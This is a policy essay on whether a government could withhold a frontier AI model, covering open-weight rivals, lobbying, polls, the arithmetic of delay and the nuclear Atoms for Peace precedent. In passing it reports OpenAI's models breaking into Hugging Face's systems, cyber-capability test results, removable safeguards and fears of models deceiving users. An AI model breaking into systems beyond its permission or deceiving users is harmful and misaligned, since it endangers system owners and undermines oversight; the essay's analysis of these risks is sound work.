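Defenders would have a better argument for access if the government's model were unique, because they would have no alternative to switch to. They could also offer something the government needs, since private companies own most of the networks it wants to protect. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). One of their principles was to "empower more defenders with cyber-capable AI", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*. Developers that want to sell such models and security firms that want to use them can make this argument together.

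### Would rivals supply what the state withholds?

The best commercial argument against withholding is that somebody else will soon sell the same thing. If so, the government hurts domestic companies without keeping the capability from anyone for long.

Two open-weight models from Chinese developers made this argument more persuasive that summer. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 a month later and published its weights soon afterwards. Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that Anthropic makes its money from.

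Some of the switching to Chinese models has causes other than American restrictions. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on public sale by then. Price matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, on hacking tasks both models could reliably solve, the Chinese DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

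How close the Chinese models are to American ones depends on the test. In June, security researchers said Z.ai's new model could match the latest American models at finding bugs, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. But an attacker also has to exploit a bug and usually get through several more layers of defence. When the British and American governments tested those skills, they found a large gap.

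*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

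The testers ran the American models without the safeguards in the public versions. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates the gap between those models and Kimi K3 for an ordinary attacker, who would have to get past the American safeguards but could remove Kimi K3's.

Other researchers have measured the gap in months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same hacking ability as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that estimate for GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. A firm that couldn't get the state's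 model might therefore find an American substitute, unless the government had stopped private companies from training one.

The bigger a model's lead over its rivals, the more effective it is to withhold the model, and the more domestic firms lose. Suppose the government wants to withhold a model for a year. If rivals are three months behind, the government keeps the capability from everyone else for three months. For the other nine, domestic firms can buy an equivalent from a rival, and the government's refusal mostly hurts American sellers. If rivals are two years behind, nobody has a substitute that year. The government then achieves what it wanted, but domestic firms lose a full year of whatever the model could have done for them.

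The government could reduce this problem by releasing each model as soon as a rival caught up with it. Domestic firms would then have no reason to buy from abroad, though they would always be several months behind the state. This policy only makes sense if the government is worried about who has the capability. If officials fear that the model itself might deceive its users, a rival catching up doesn't make it any safer to release.

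A state project's lead might also last longer than these measurements suggest, because they all come from a period when American companies were selling their best models. Chinese developers could therefore use distillation (training on another model's answers). Outsiders could not do this with a model that the government never let them use. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting flaws, which would make sense because American developers block many answers about hacking and leave little to copy.

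Withholding could also make rivals try harder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that each American attempt to protect the lead gives others another reason to work around it. But foreign developers may not always release their models immediately. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay is still much shorter than the year in the example.

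### Firms that want more control

Some companies want the government to restrict AI, or at least their competitors. Amazon's warning helped bring about the June shutdown. In July the leaders of several other companies published competing proposals, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* summarises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to make safety tests compulsory. He also wanted it to do more to keep Chinese developers from getting advanced chips and distilling American models, which help them build open-weight models, though he didn't support banning such models outright. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release.

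Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia recruited Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone powerful AI would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

These positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. Anthropic sells closed models, and cheap Chinese models take its customers. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since mandatory testing could delay Anthropic's own releases, and OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter even though they also sell closed models. The disagreement helps a government that wants to withhold a model, because it can probably find some large companies to defend almost any restriction.

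### Lobbying and the November elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These totals cover everything from data centres to chip exports, so they don't show how much went to arguing for the release of models.

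Campaign spending was much larger, and the industry was divided there too. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million spent by groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that favour safety rules or are hostile to the industry.

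The light-regulation side got little for its money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan also reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. By October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

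The defeats don't prove that voters were punishing the industry, because Democrats won by a wide margin nationally and most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. But members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did a year ago, and so would a government that withheld a model.

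A state project with no private competitor would face pressure from different companies than in 2026, when the developers had finished products and knew what each week of delay cost them. No company would have a frontier model to sell, and banks, drug companies and software firms would be asking for a model they had never used. Some of them might prefer no release to one that also helped their competitors. The project's contractors and chip suppliers would probably press hardest, because they would know what the model could do and could ask for access in return for their work.

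## Would voters accept waiting for medical and economic benefits?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they care more about AI being safe than about getting it soon. They give up nothing by saying so, but a government that withheld a model capable of finding cures would be asking them for a real sacrifice. None of the surveys below asked about a finished model that the government was withholding, or about one that could cure a disease.

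### Safety or speed

The polling company Gallup asked the most direct question, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. It asked whether the government should keep its safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a Change Research poll that raised the possibility of losing the American lead to China. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June, just after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and just before the government restricted it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) covers a survey from later that month, during the restriction.

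| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if China might take the lead? | Majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
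| AI Policy Institute | Same | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Should the government be able to block a system found to pose a risk? | About 80% in favour |
| Verasight | Same | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% government, 15% companies |

Party makes little difference to support for keeping the rules. According to a memo from the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), Gallup found 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in favour.

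The wording probably enlarged some of these majorities. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and its description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons. Verasight asked about a system "found to pose a risk", so people didn't have to consider whether the finding was right. They would have to in a real dispute, such as the one in June, when officials thought Amazon's finding was alarming and many security experts thought it was trivial. When Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked whom people trusted to judge that particular model, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

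Surveys of general attitudes toward AI point the same way, though. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Nine percent were more excited than concerned, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults that February and March and found that 17 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected it to be bad. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

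People can want regulation without trusting the government to run AI. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, carried out in November and December 2025. Only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 15 percent for AI companies and 43 percent for independent experts. Voters might therefore accept a long delay more readily if independent experts had recommended it.

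### Hopes for medicine and growth

The YouGov survey also had people choose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48 percent. People could also choose what they saw as the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Putting safety before growth got 44 percent, but slowing AI development for safety got only 27 percent. Nobody had to choose between a cure and safety, so the survey doesn't show which they would prefer.

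Americans are less certain that AI will improve their health. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 37 percent expect its use in diagnosis and treatment to lead to better health and 36 percent expect worse. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable with AI doing such tasks in their own care. But these questions were about AI in the doctor's office. A patient could take an AI-designed drug without dealing with the AI, so people who dislike AI doctors might still demand AI-designed cures.

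The public also expects less from AI than the people who build it do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The published findings suggest that many people who choose safety over speed don't think they are giving up a discovery of that size, though they cover only expectations, not views on release.

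The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1 percent. If growth would otherwise be about 2 percent, losing the median American's predicted gain for a year would leave the economy about 3 percent smaller, or roughly $1 trillion at its present size. Withholding one model would cost only part of that, because companies would presumably still be selling others.

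### From general caution to a known cure

Support for a restriction can fall when people hear about an alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 percent of voters wanted to ban a local data centre if it would operate without any AI rules, but only 38 percent wanted the ban when they could have a data centre with safeguards instead. Support for withholding a model might fall similarly if people knew what the model could do for them.

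People seem to learn the value of AI by using it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American freelancer who got a correct diagnosis with Claude's help after more than nine years of wrong ones. This is one anecdote from a study of people who had already chosen to use Claude. The YouGov survey provides somewhat better evidence. Its figures imply that about a quarter of Americans would have felt significant disruption if AI had disappeared overnight. Use has grown since then. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of adults used a language model in a typical week of May 2026, compared with 52 percent in early 2025.

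Wider use has not made the public keener on AI, according to Pew's figures. The heaviest users in the YouGov survey were less likely to want AI slowed down, yet 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in its development and regulation, compared with 71 percent of all respondents. If a model were secret, people could learn what they were missing only from a leak, an official announcement or a rival's model.

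The evidence that patients organise is much stronger, though it comes from campaigns for access to drugs. In October 1988 around a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental treatments. By the end of 1992 the agency had created a "parallel track", which gave some patients drugs that were still in trials, and a quicker route to approval for drugs that showed early signs of working. The activists were only partly responsible for these changes, because drug companies and the White House also wanted faster approvals.

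Patients have had less success establishing a right to treatment. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. A 2018 "right to try" law lets them ask a manufacturer for some of these drugs without the FDA's permission, but the manufacturer can refuse. Patients would also find it harder to campaign for a secret model than for a drug they could name. Campaigning would be easier if officials announced that the model had designed a promising treatment for Alzheimer's, but patients would probably demand the treatment, which the government could release while keeping the weights.

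Older people would be important to such a campaign, because they are more likely both to be ill and to vote. They are more worried than younger people about AI in general, but more hopeful about its effects on health. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned about AI than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Yam and colleagues found that 42 percent of the oldest group expected AI to improve patients' health and 26 percent expected it to make their health worse, compared with 31 and 45 percent of adults under 30. Younger people have also been turning against AI in general, with 47 percent of adults under 30 telling Gallup (2026) that it does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025.

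A government would struggle to show voters what harm it had prevented. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who pause AI too early may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. He gives no evidence that this has happened.

The history of thalidomide suggests that a regulator gets credit for delay when the public can see the harm it prevented. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Doctors abroad then linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress strengthened the FDA's powers. Americans could see what she had prevented because it had happened in other countries. If only one government had a dangerous model and never released it, voters would have no such comparison.

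### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If releasing a model led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. So if a year of extra safety work cut the risk of the model killing everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points, waiting would save more lives on average than releasing the model immediately.

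In general, the reduction in risk needed to break even is the number of lives lost by waiting divided by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Lives lost by waiting | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 million | 0.07 |
| The treatments prevent 1 percent of deaths | 600,000 | 0.007 |
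| The treatments prevent half of deaths | 30 million | 0.37 |
| The wait lasts three months | 1.5 million | 0.02 |
| Each treatment adds 10 years of life, and extinction costs each person 40 | 6 million | 0.02 |
| The catastrophe would kill 100 million people | 6 million | 6 |
| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, which count equally | 6 million | 0.006 |

The size of the feared catastrophe matters most. A government that fears extinction can justify a year's wait that reduces the risk only slightly, but one that fears an attack killing 100 million people needs a reduction of six percentage points. The June restrictions were meant to prevent hacking, which would probably kill far fewer people than that, so giving up treatments on this scale would be very hard to justify.

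How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and each year of safety work halves it. The first three years reduce the risk by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points, so each is worth waiting for. The fourth would reduce it by only 0.06 points, so the government should release the model after three years. If the risk began at 0.1 percent, even the first year would reduce it by only 0.05 points, and the government should release the model at once. This assumes that nobody else releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

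New treatments would also take years to pass trials and reach patients. If they took ten years to have their full effect, a year's delay would cause few deaths at first but about 6 million in the end, unless medicine caught up in some other way.

Nobody can measure the risk from a new kind of AI to within a tenth of a percentage point, and experts' estimates differ by far more than that. Patients could point to the number of people who die from a particular disease, while officials would have to defend the delay with a disputed estimate of the risk.

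### Bostrom's case for speed

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the 2026 paper, he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would stop them from ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of immediately killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

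That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, and they account for people who dislike risking their lives or care less about the distant future. In most cases, the best delay in these models is between zero and a few years. Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have built it. A state project that withheld a finished model for a year could fit this advice well. But Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight.

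His timing models overstate the harm of a short wait because they assume that one person in 40 dies each year. That would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. An average of 40 remaining years of life doesn't imply that death rate, because most deaths come in old age. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's wait would have to reduce the risk of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points to break even, compared with about 2.5 on his assumption.

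In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering only people who are already alive, and argues that most people would find the proposed gamble absurd. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. Häggström cites no poll on the gamble, but the surveys above suggest that he is closer to public opinion than Bostrom is.

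One commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defended its focus on living people, arguing that voters and governments give little weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now. They also care relatively little about foreigners, but this hardly affects the calculation. About 3 million of 340 million Americans die each year, so preventing a tenth of one year's deaths would be worth a reduction of about 0.09 percentage points in the risk of killing all Americans. Another commenter worried that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says the calculations don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

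He also points out that the best timing differs between people. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. Some grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, though some of those grandchildren would want an earlier launch to help their grandparents.

### A share of the money

Many voters want money from AI, and a government could give it to them without releasing a model. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a fund overseen by an independent commission, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and would finance direct payments to Americans, as well as health care, education and housing. If the fund earned $300 billion a year and divided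 those earnings equally among Americans, each would get about $880 a year.

The idea of public stakes in AI companies has support outside the left. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take such stakes, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman told Sanders he supported some public ownership but not 50 percent. It described the bill as unlikely to become law. It also reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives.

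To test how much Sanders's name affected support, Verasight described the stock transfer to some people as his proposal and to others without naming him. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 48 percent with his name and 59 percent without it.

Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argues that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations. It would also give voters, as well as officials, a financial reason to want models released, because each delay could reduce payments that depended on AI revenue. A government could avoid this by funding the payments through general taxation, or by licensing drugs its own model had designed. Someone with an incurable illness would still want whatever treatments the model could find.

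## How did the American nuclear monopoly give way to Atoms for Peace?

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a government monopoly on a dual-use technology that also promised large public benefits. In 1946 Congress gave the government control of nearly everything nuclear. In 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors and officials to share reactor technology with other countries. Most of the pressure for this change came from the government itself, which then spent years persuading companies and foreign governments to accept what it offered.

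### The monopoly of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to run the American nuclear programme. The government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium and the plants that made them. Private companies could not own reactors, and officials could tell other countries almost nothing, even Britain, which had helped build the bomb. One observer called the arrangement an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy, according to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory.

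While Congress was writing the Act, American diplomats were offering to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for a worldwide atomic development authority. *Atoms for Peace* (Pandey, 2011) says the authority would control or monitor all activities that lead to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

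For the next six years the Commission spent nearly all its effort on weapons. Uranium was too scarce for both bombs and power stations, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an official Department of Energy history. The Commission sent radioactive isotopes to friendly countries for medicine and research, but it had no commercial reactor to withhold. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced a small amount of electricity in December 1951, and the Commission's other designs were no closer to commercial use.

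### The speech and the new law

The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, and in August 1953 the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers "serve the needs rather than the fears of mankind" by giving uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would use them for medicine, farming and electricity.

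American law did not yet allow much of this. Congress argued over a new Atomic Energy Act for more than six months in 1954, including one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Republicans wanted companies to own nuclear plants, while Democrats feared the bill would give away technology the public had paid for. The Act that Eisenhower signed on 30 August let companies build and run reactors under licence and let the government exchange technical information with other countries. The government still owned the fuel and kept weapon designs secret.

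Officials then had to decide what to declassify. By February 1956 they had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, according to the historian John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*. They released about a third completely and opened another quarter to industry engineers who held a limited clearance.

In August 1955 hundreds of scientists and engineers met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear technology. The United States flew in a working research reactor for the exhibition and afterwards sold it to Switzerland. Soviet and American researchers discussed their work fairly openly for the first time since the war. Krige describes the conference as a place for both sides to gather intelligence as well as exchange science.

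The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It mainly carried out inspections and provided technical help, and never held the large pool of uranium Eisenhower had described. The US Senate distrusted it enough to insist that Congress approve any transfer of nuclear material to it. The US Atomic Energy Commission also preferred to deal with countries one at a time because, as Holl and colleagues explain, this gave Washington more economic and political leverage.

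### Why did Washington open up?

Eisenhower understood that American nuclear knowledge was what Holl and colleagues call a "wasting asset", because other countries would acquire it through their own work. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives Soviet advances in weapons and commercial competition from Britain and Canada as the main causes of the change in policy. Soviet bombs reduced what secrecy could protect, though they were not in themselves a reason to offer other countries reactors. The United States could still use its lead to gain influence by sharing its technology if it acted soon.

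The end of the uranium shortage mattered too. By 1954 the government had enough to supply reactors abroad without reducing its military stockpile. In 1948, a president who wanted to share reactors would have had to take the fuel from the bomb programme.

Propaganda best explains the timing and tone of the speech. Eisenhower recruited C.D. Jackson from the publisher of *Time* magazine to help, and Jackson wanted to challenge what he saw as a Soviet near-monopoly on talk of peace. Aides suggested that the United States donate an amount of fissile material it could easily spare but the Soviets would struggle to match. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 841 nuclear weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960, according to figures Krige cites.

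The "Bravo" hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, took place in March 1954, almost three months after the speech. Krige dates it to March 1953, so part of his argument, that the speech was a response to the outcry over the test, can't be right. The outcry may have made the programme more valuable to Washington later.

Propaganda also explains the domestic changes less well than the foreign ones. The National Security Council had made competitive nuclear power a national goal in March 1953, and the Commission sent draft bills to the White House budget office three weeks before the speech. Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, concludes that the programme had several aims: quieting fear of the bomb, helping American businesses, supporting development abroad and strengthening alliances.

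### A government looking for customers

Companies were interested in nuclear power but didn't want to pay for it. General Electric and Westinghouse would not develop reactors without financial guarantees, because the engineering was difficult and profits looked unlikely. Krige describes the private sector as immensely reluctant. The Commission had no good economic argument to offer, so it appealed to the contest with the Soviet Union.

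The Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh was one exception. It offered a site and a turbine for the first full-scale plant, at Shippingport, and offered to pay part of the reactor's cost. The Commission told Congress the offer was almost too good to believe. But the government would own the reactor, which had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price.

The Commission then invited companies to build their own reactors. It would lend them the fuel, open its laboratories to them and pay part of the development costs. The Commission received only four proposals in the first round, and two were for government projects with some industrial participation. Manufacturers also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million per accident beyond private insurance coverage.

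Some of the demand came from Democrats in Congress, who tried in 1956 to make the Commission build six large reactors because they thought the United States was losing a race with the Soviet Union and Britain. Their bill passed the Senate and failed in the House by 12 votes. Its supporters were asking the government to build more rather than to release something it was withholding.

In 1957 the Shah of Iran wanted help with economic and military development, and American officials chose a civilian nuclear agreement as one way to provide it, according to the Wilson Center's *Atomizing Iran*. The United States also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. These small reactors, used for experiments, training and making isotopes, were affordable and prestigious.

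Large power reactors were harder to sell. Western European governments formed a joint nuclear programme, Euratom, with strong American support, but it had lost much of its urgency by 1960 because coal production had risen and Middle Eastern oil was cheap. Nicholas Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than 20 countries signed nuclear power agreements with the United States or another supplier but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Some may have wanted a reactor but been unable to afford one. Still, if demand had broken the monopoly, more of these countries would probably have started building.

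Government policy was therefore the main cause, at least for power reactors. Foreign scientists did want isotopes, training and research reactors, but nobody had enough leverage to force Washington to provide them.

### What followed

The programme grew quickly. By early 1957, 12 countries had ordered 15 research reactors from six American manufacturers. A school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had trained 162 students in nuclear science and engineering, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries. The United States also gave away technical libraries. By 1961 it had signed 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research, with 37 countries and West Berlin.

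Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne-Led Effort Shrinks Global Nuclear Weapons Risk* (2022) traces hundreds of research reactors to Eisenhower's speech. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. Since 1978 Argonne has led an effort to convert such reactors, including some that the Soviet Union supplied, to a safer fuel. Converting one reactor in Kazakhstan took a decade.

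India showed how a country could turn civilian help to military use. All reactors that run on uranium make some plutonium, but to use it in a bomb, a country has to separate it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Over the following two decades, American laboratories trained more than 1,000 Indian scientists and engineers, and India based its reprocessing plant on a method that American scientists had made public. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so in its own view it had kept its promise.

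The suppliers responded by tightening their terms. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules, and in 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries that would not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. It also tried to keep reprocessing and uranium enrichment technology even from its closest partners, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse this technology to every country that did not already have it, but they could not agree to do so.

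### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

One Indian test doesn't show how often civilian aid leads to weapons. Two political scientists have tried to measure this, with opposite results.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

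Miller looked only at power reactors. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor running or under construction in a given year, and whether it began a weapons programme the next year. He then adjusted for differences such as wealth, industry and military threats.

| | Fuhrmann | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian activity measured | Cooperation agreements, 1950 to 2000 | Power reactors running or under construction, 1954 to 2000 |
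| Research reactors and training | Included | Excluded |
| Starting a weapons programme | More likely with aid | No clear link |
| Acquiring the bomb | More likely with aid | 4 of 9 programmes succeeded with power reactors, 3 of 8 without |

In Miller's unadjusted figures, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 percent for the rest. This seems to support the usual fear that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap shrinks a great deal between countries with similar wealth and industry. In seven of Miller's nine statistical models, countries with reactors were less likely to start a weapons programme, though never by enough to rule out chance.

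Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in his dataset, four of them in countries with a power reactor running or under construction. One of the four was Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, even the unadjusted link between reactors and weapons programmes is unconvincing. Miller acknowledges that such rare events make any effect hard to detect. Fuhrmann has the same difficulty, because his data cover 2,000 agreements but similarly few weapons programmes.

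Miller suggests two reasons why power reactors might not increase the overall risk, even though they give a country useful skills and materials. One is that reactors attract attention. In a set of 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 15 percent of the weapons programmes in countries with power reactors and 52 percent of those elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which assessments to declassify. Analysts also overestimated programmes more often in countries with reactors, so they may have been more suspicious of these countries without being more accurate.

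Power reactors also make a country dependent on suppliers. In 1977 most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on their nuclear programme argued for accepting American demands, because Taiwan expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because of threats to their nuclear supplies. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of its power programme, but cheap American enriched uranium drew it towards reactors that would have left a weapons programme open to American inspection. All three countries were friends of the United States and depended on it in other ways, so nuclear fuel was only part of the pressure.

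The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fuhrmann's broad definition of aid includes the research reactor and training that India used, and Miller leaves both out. A country that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so some of the link Fuhrmann finds between aid and weapons may reflect motives that existed before the aid. Miller doesn't deny that nuclear knowledge makes weapons easier to build, but says that testing for this would be almost a tautology. Together, the studies seem to show that technical help makes a bomb easier to build, and that suppliers can sometimes offset this if the recipient continues to need them.

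### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

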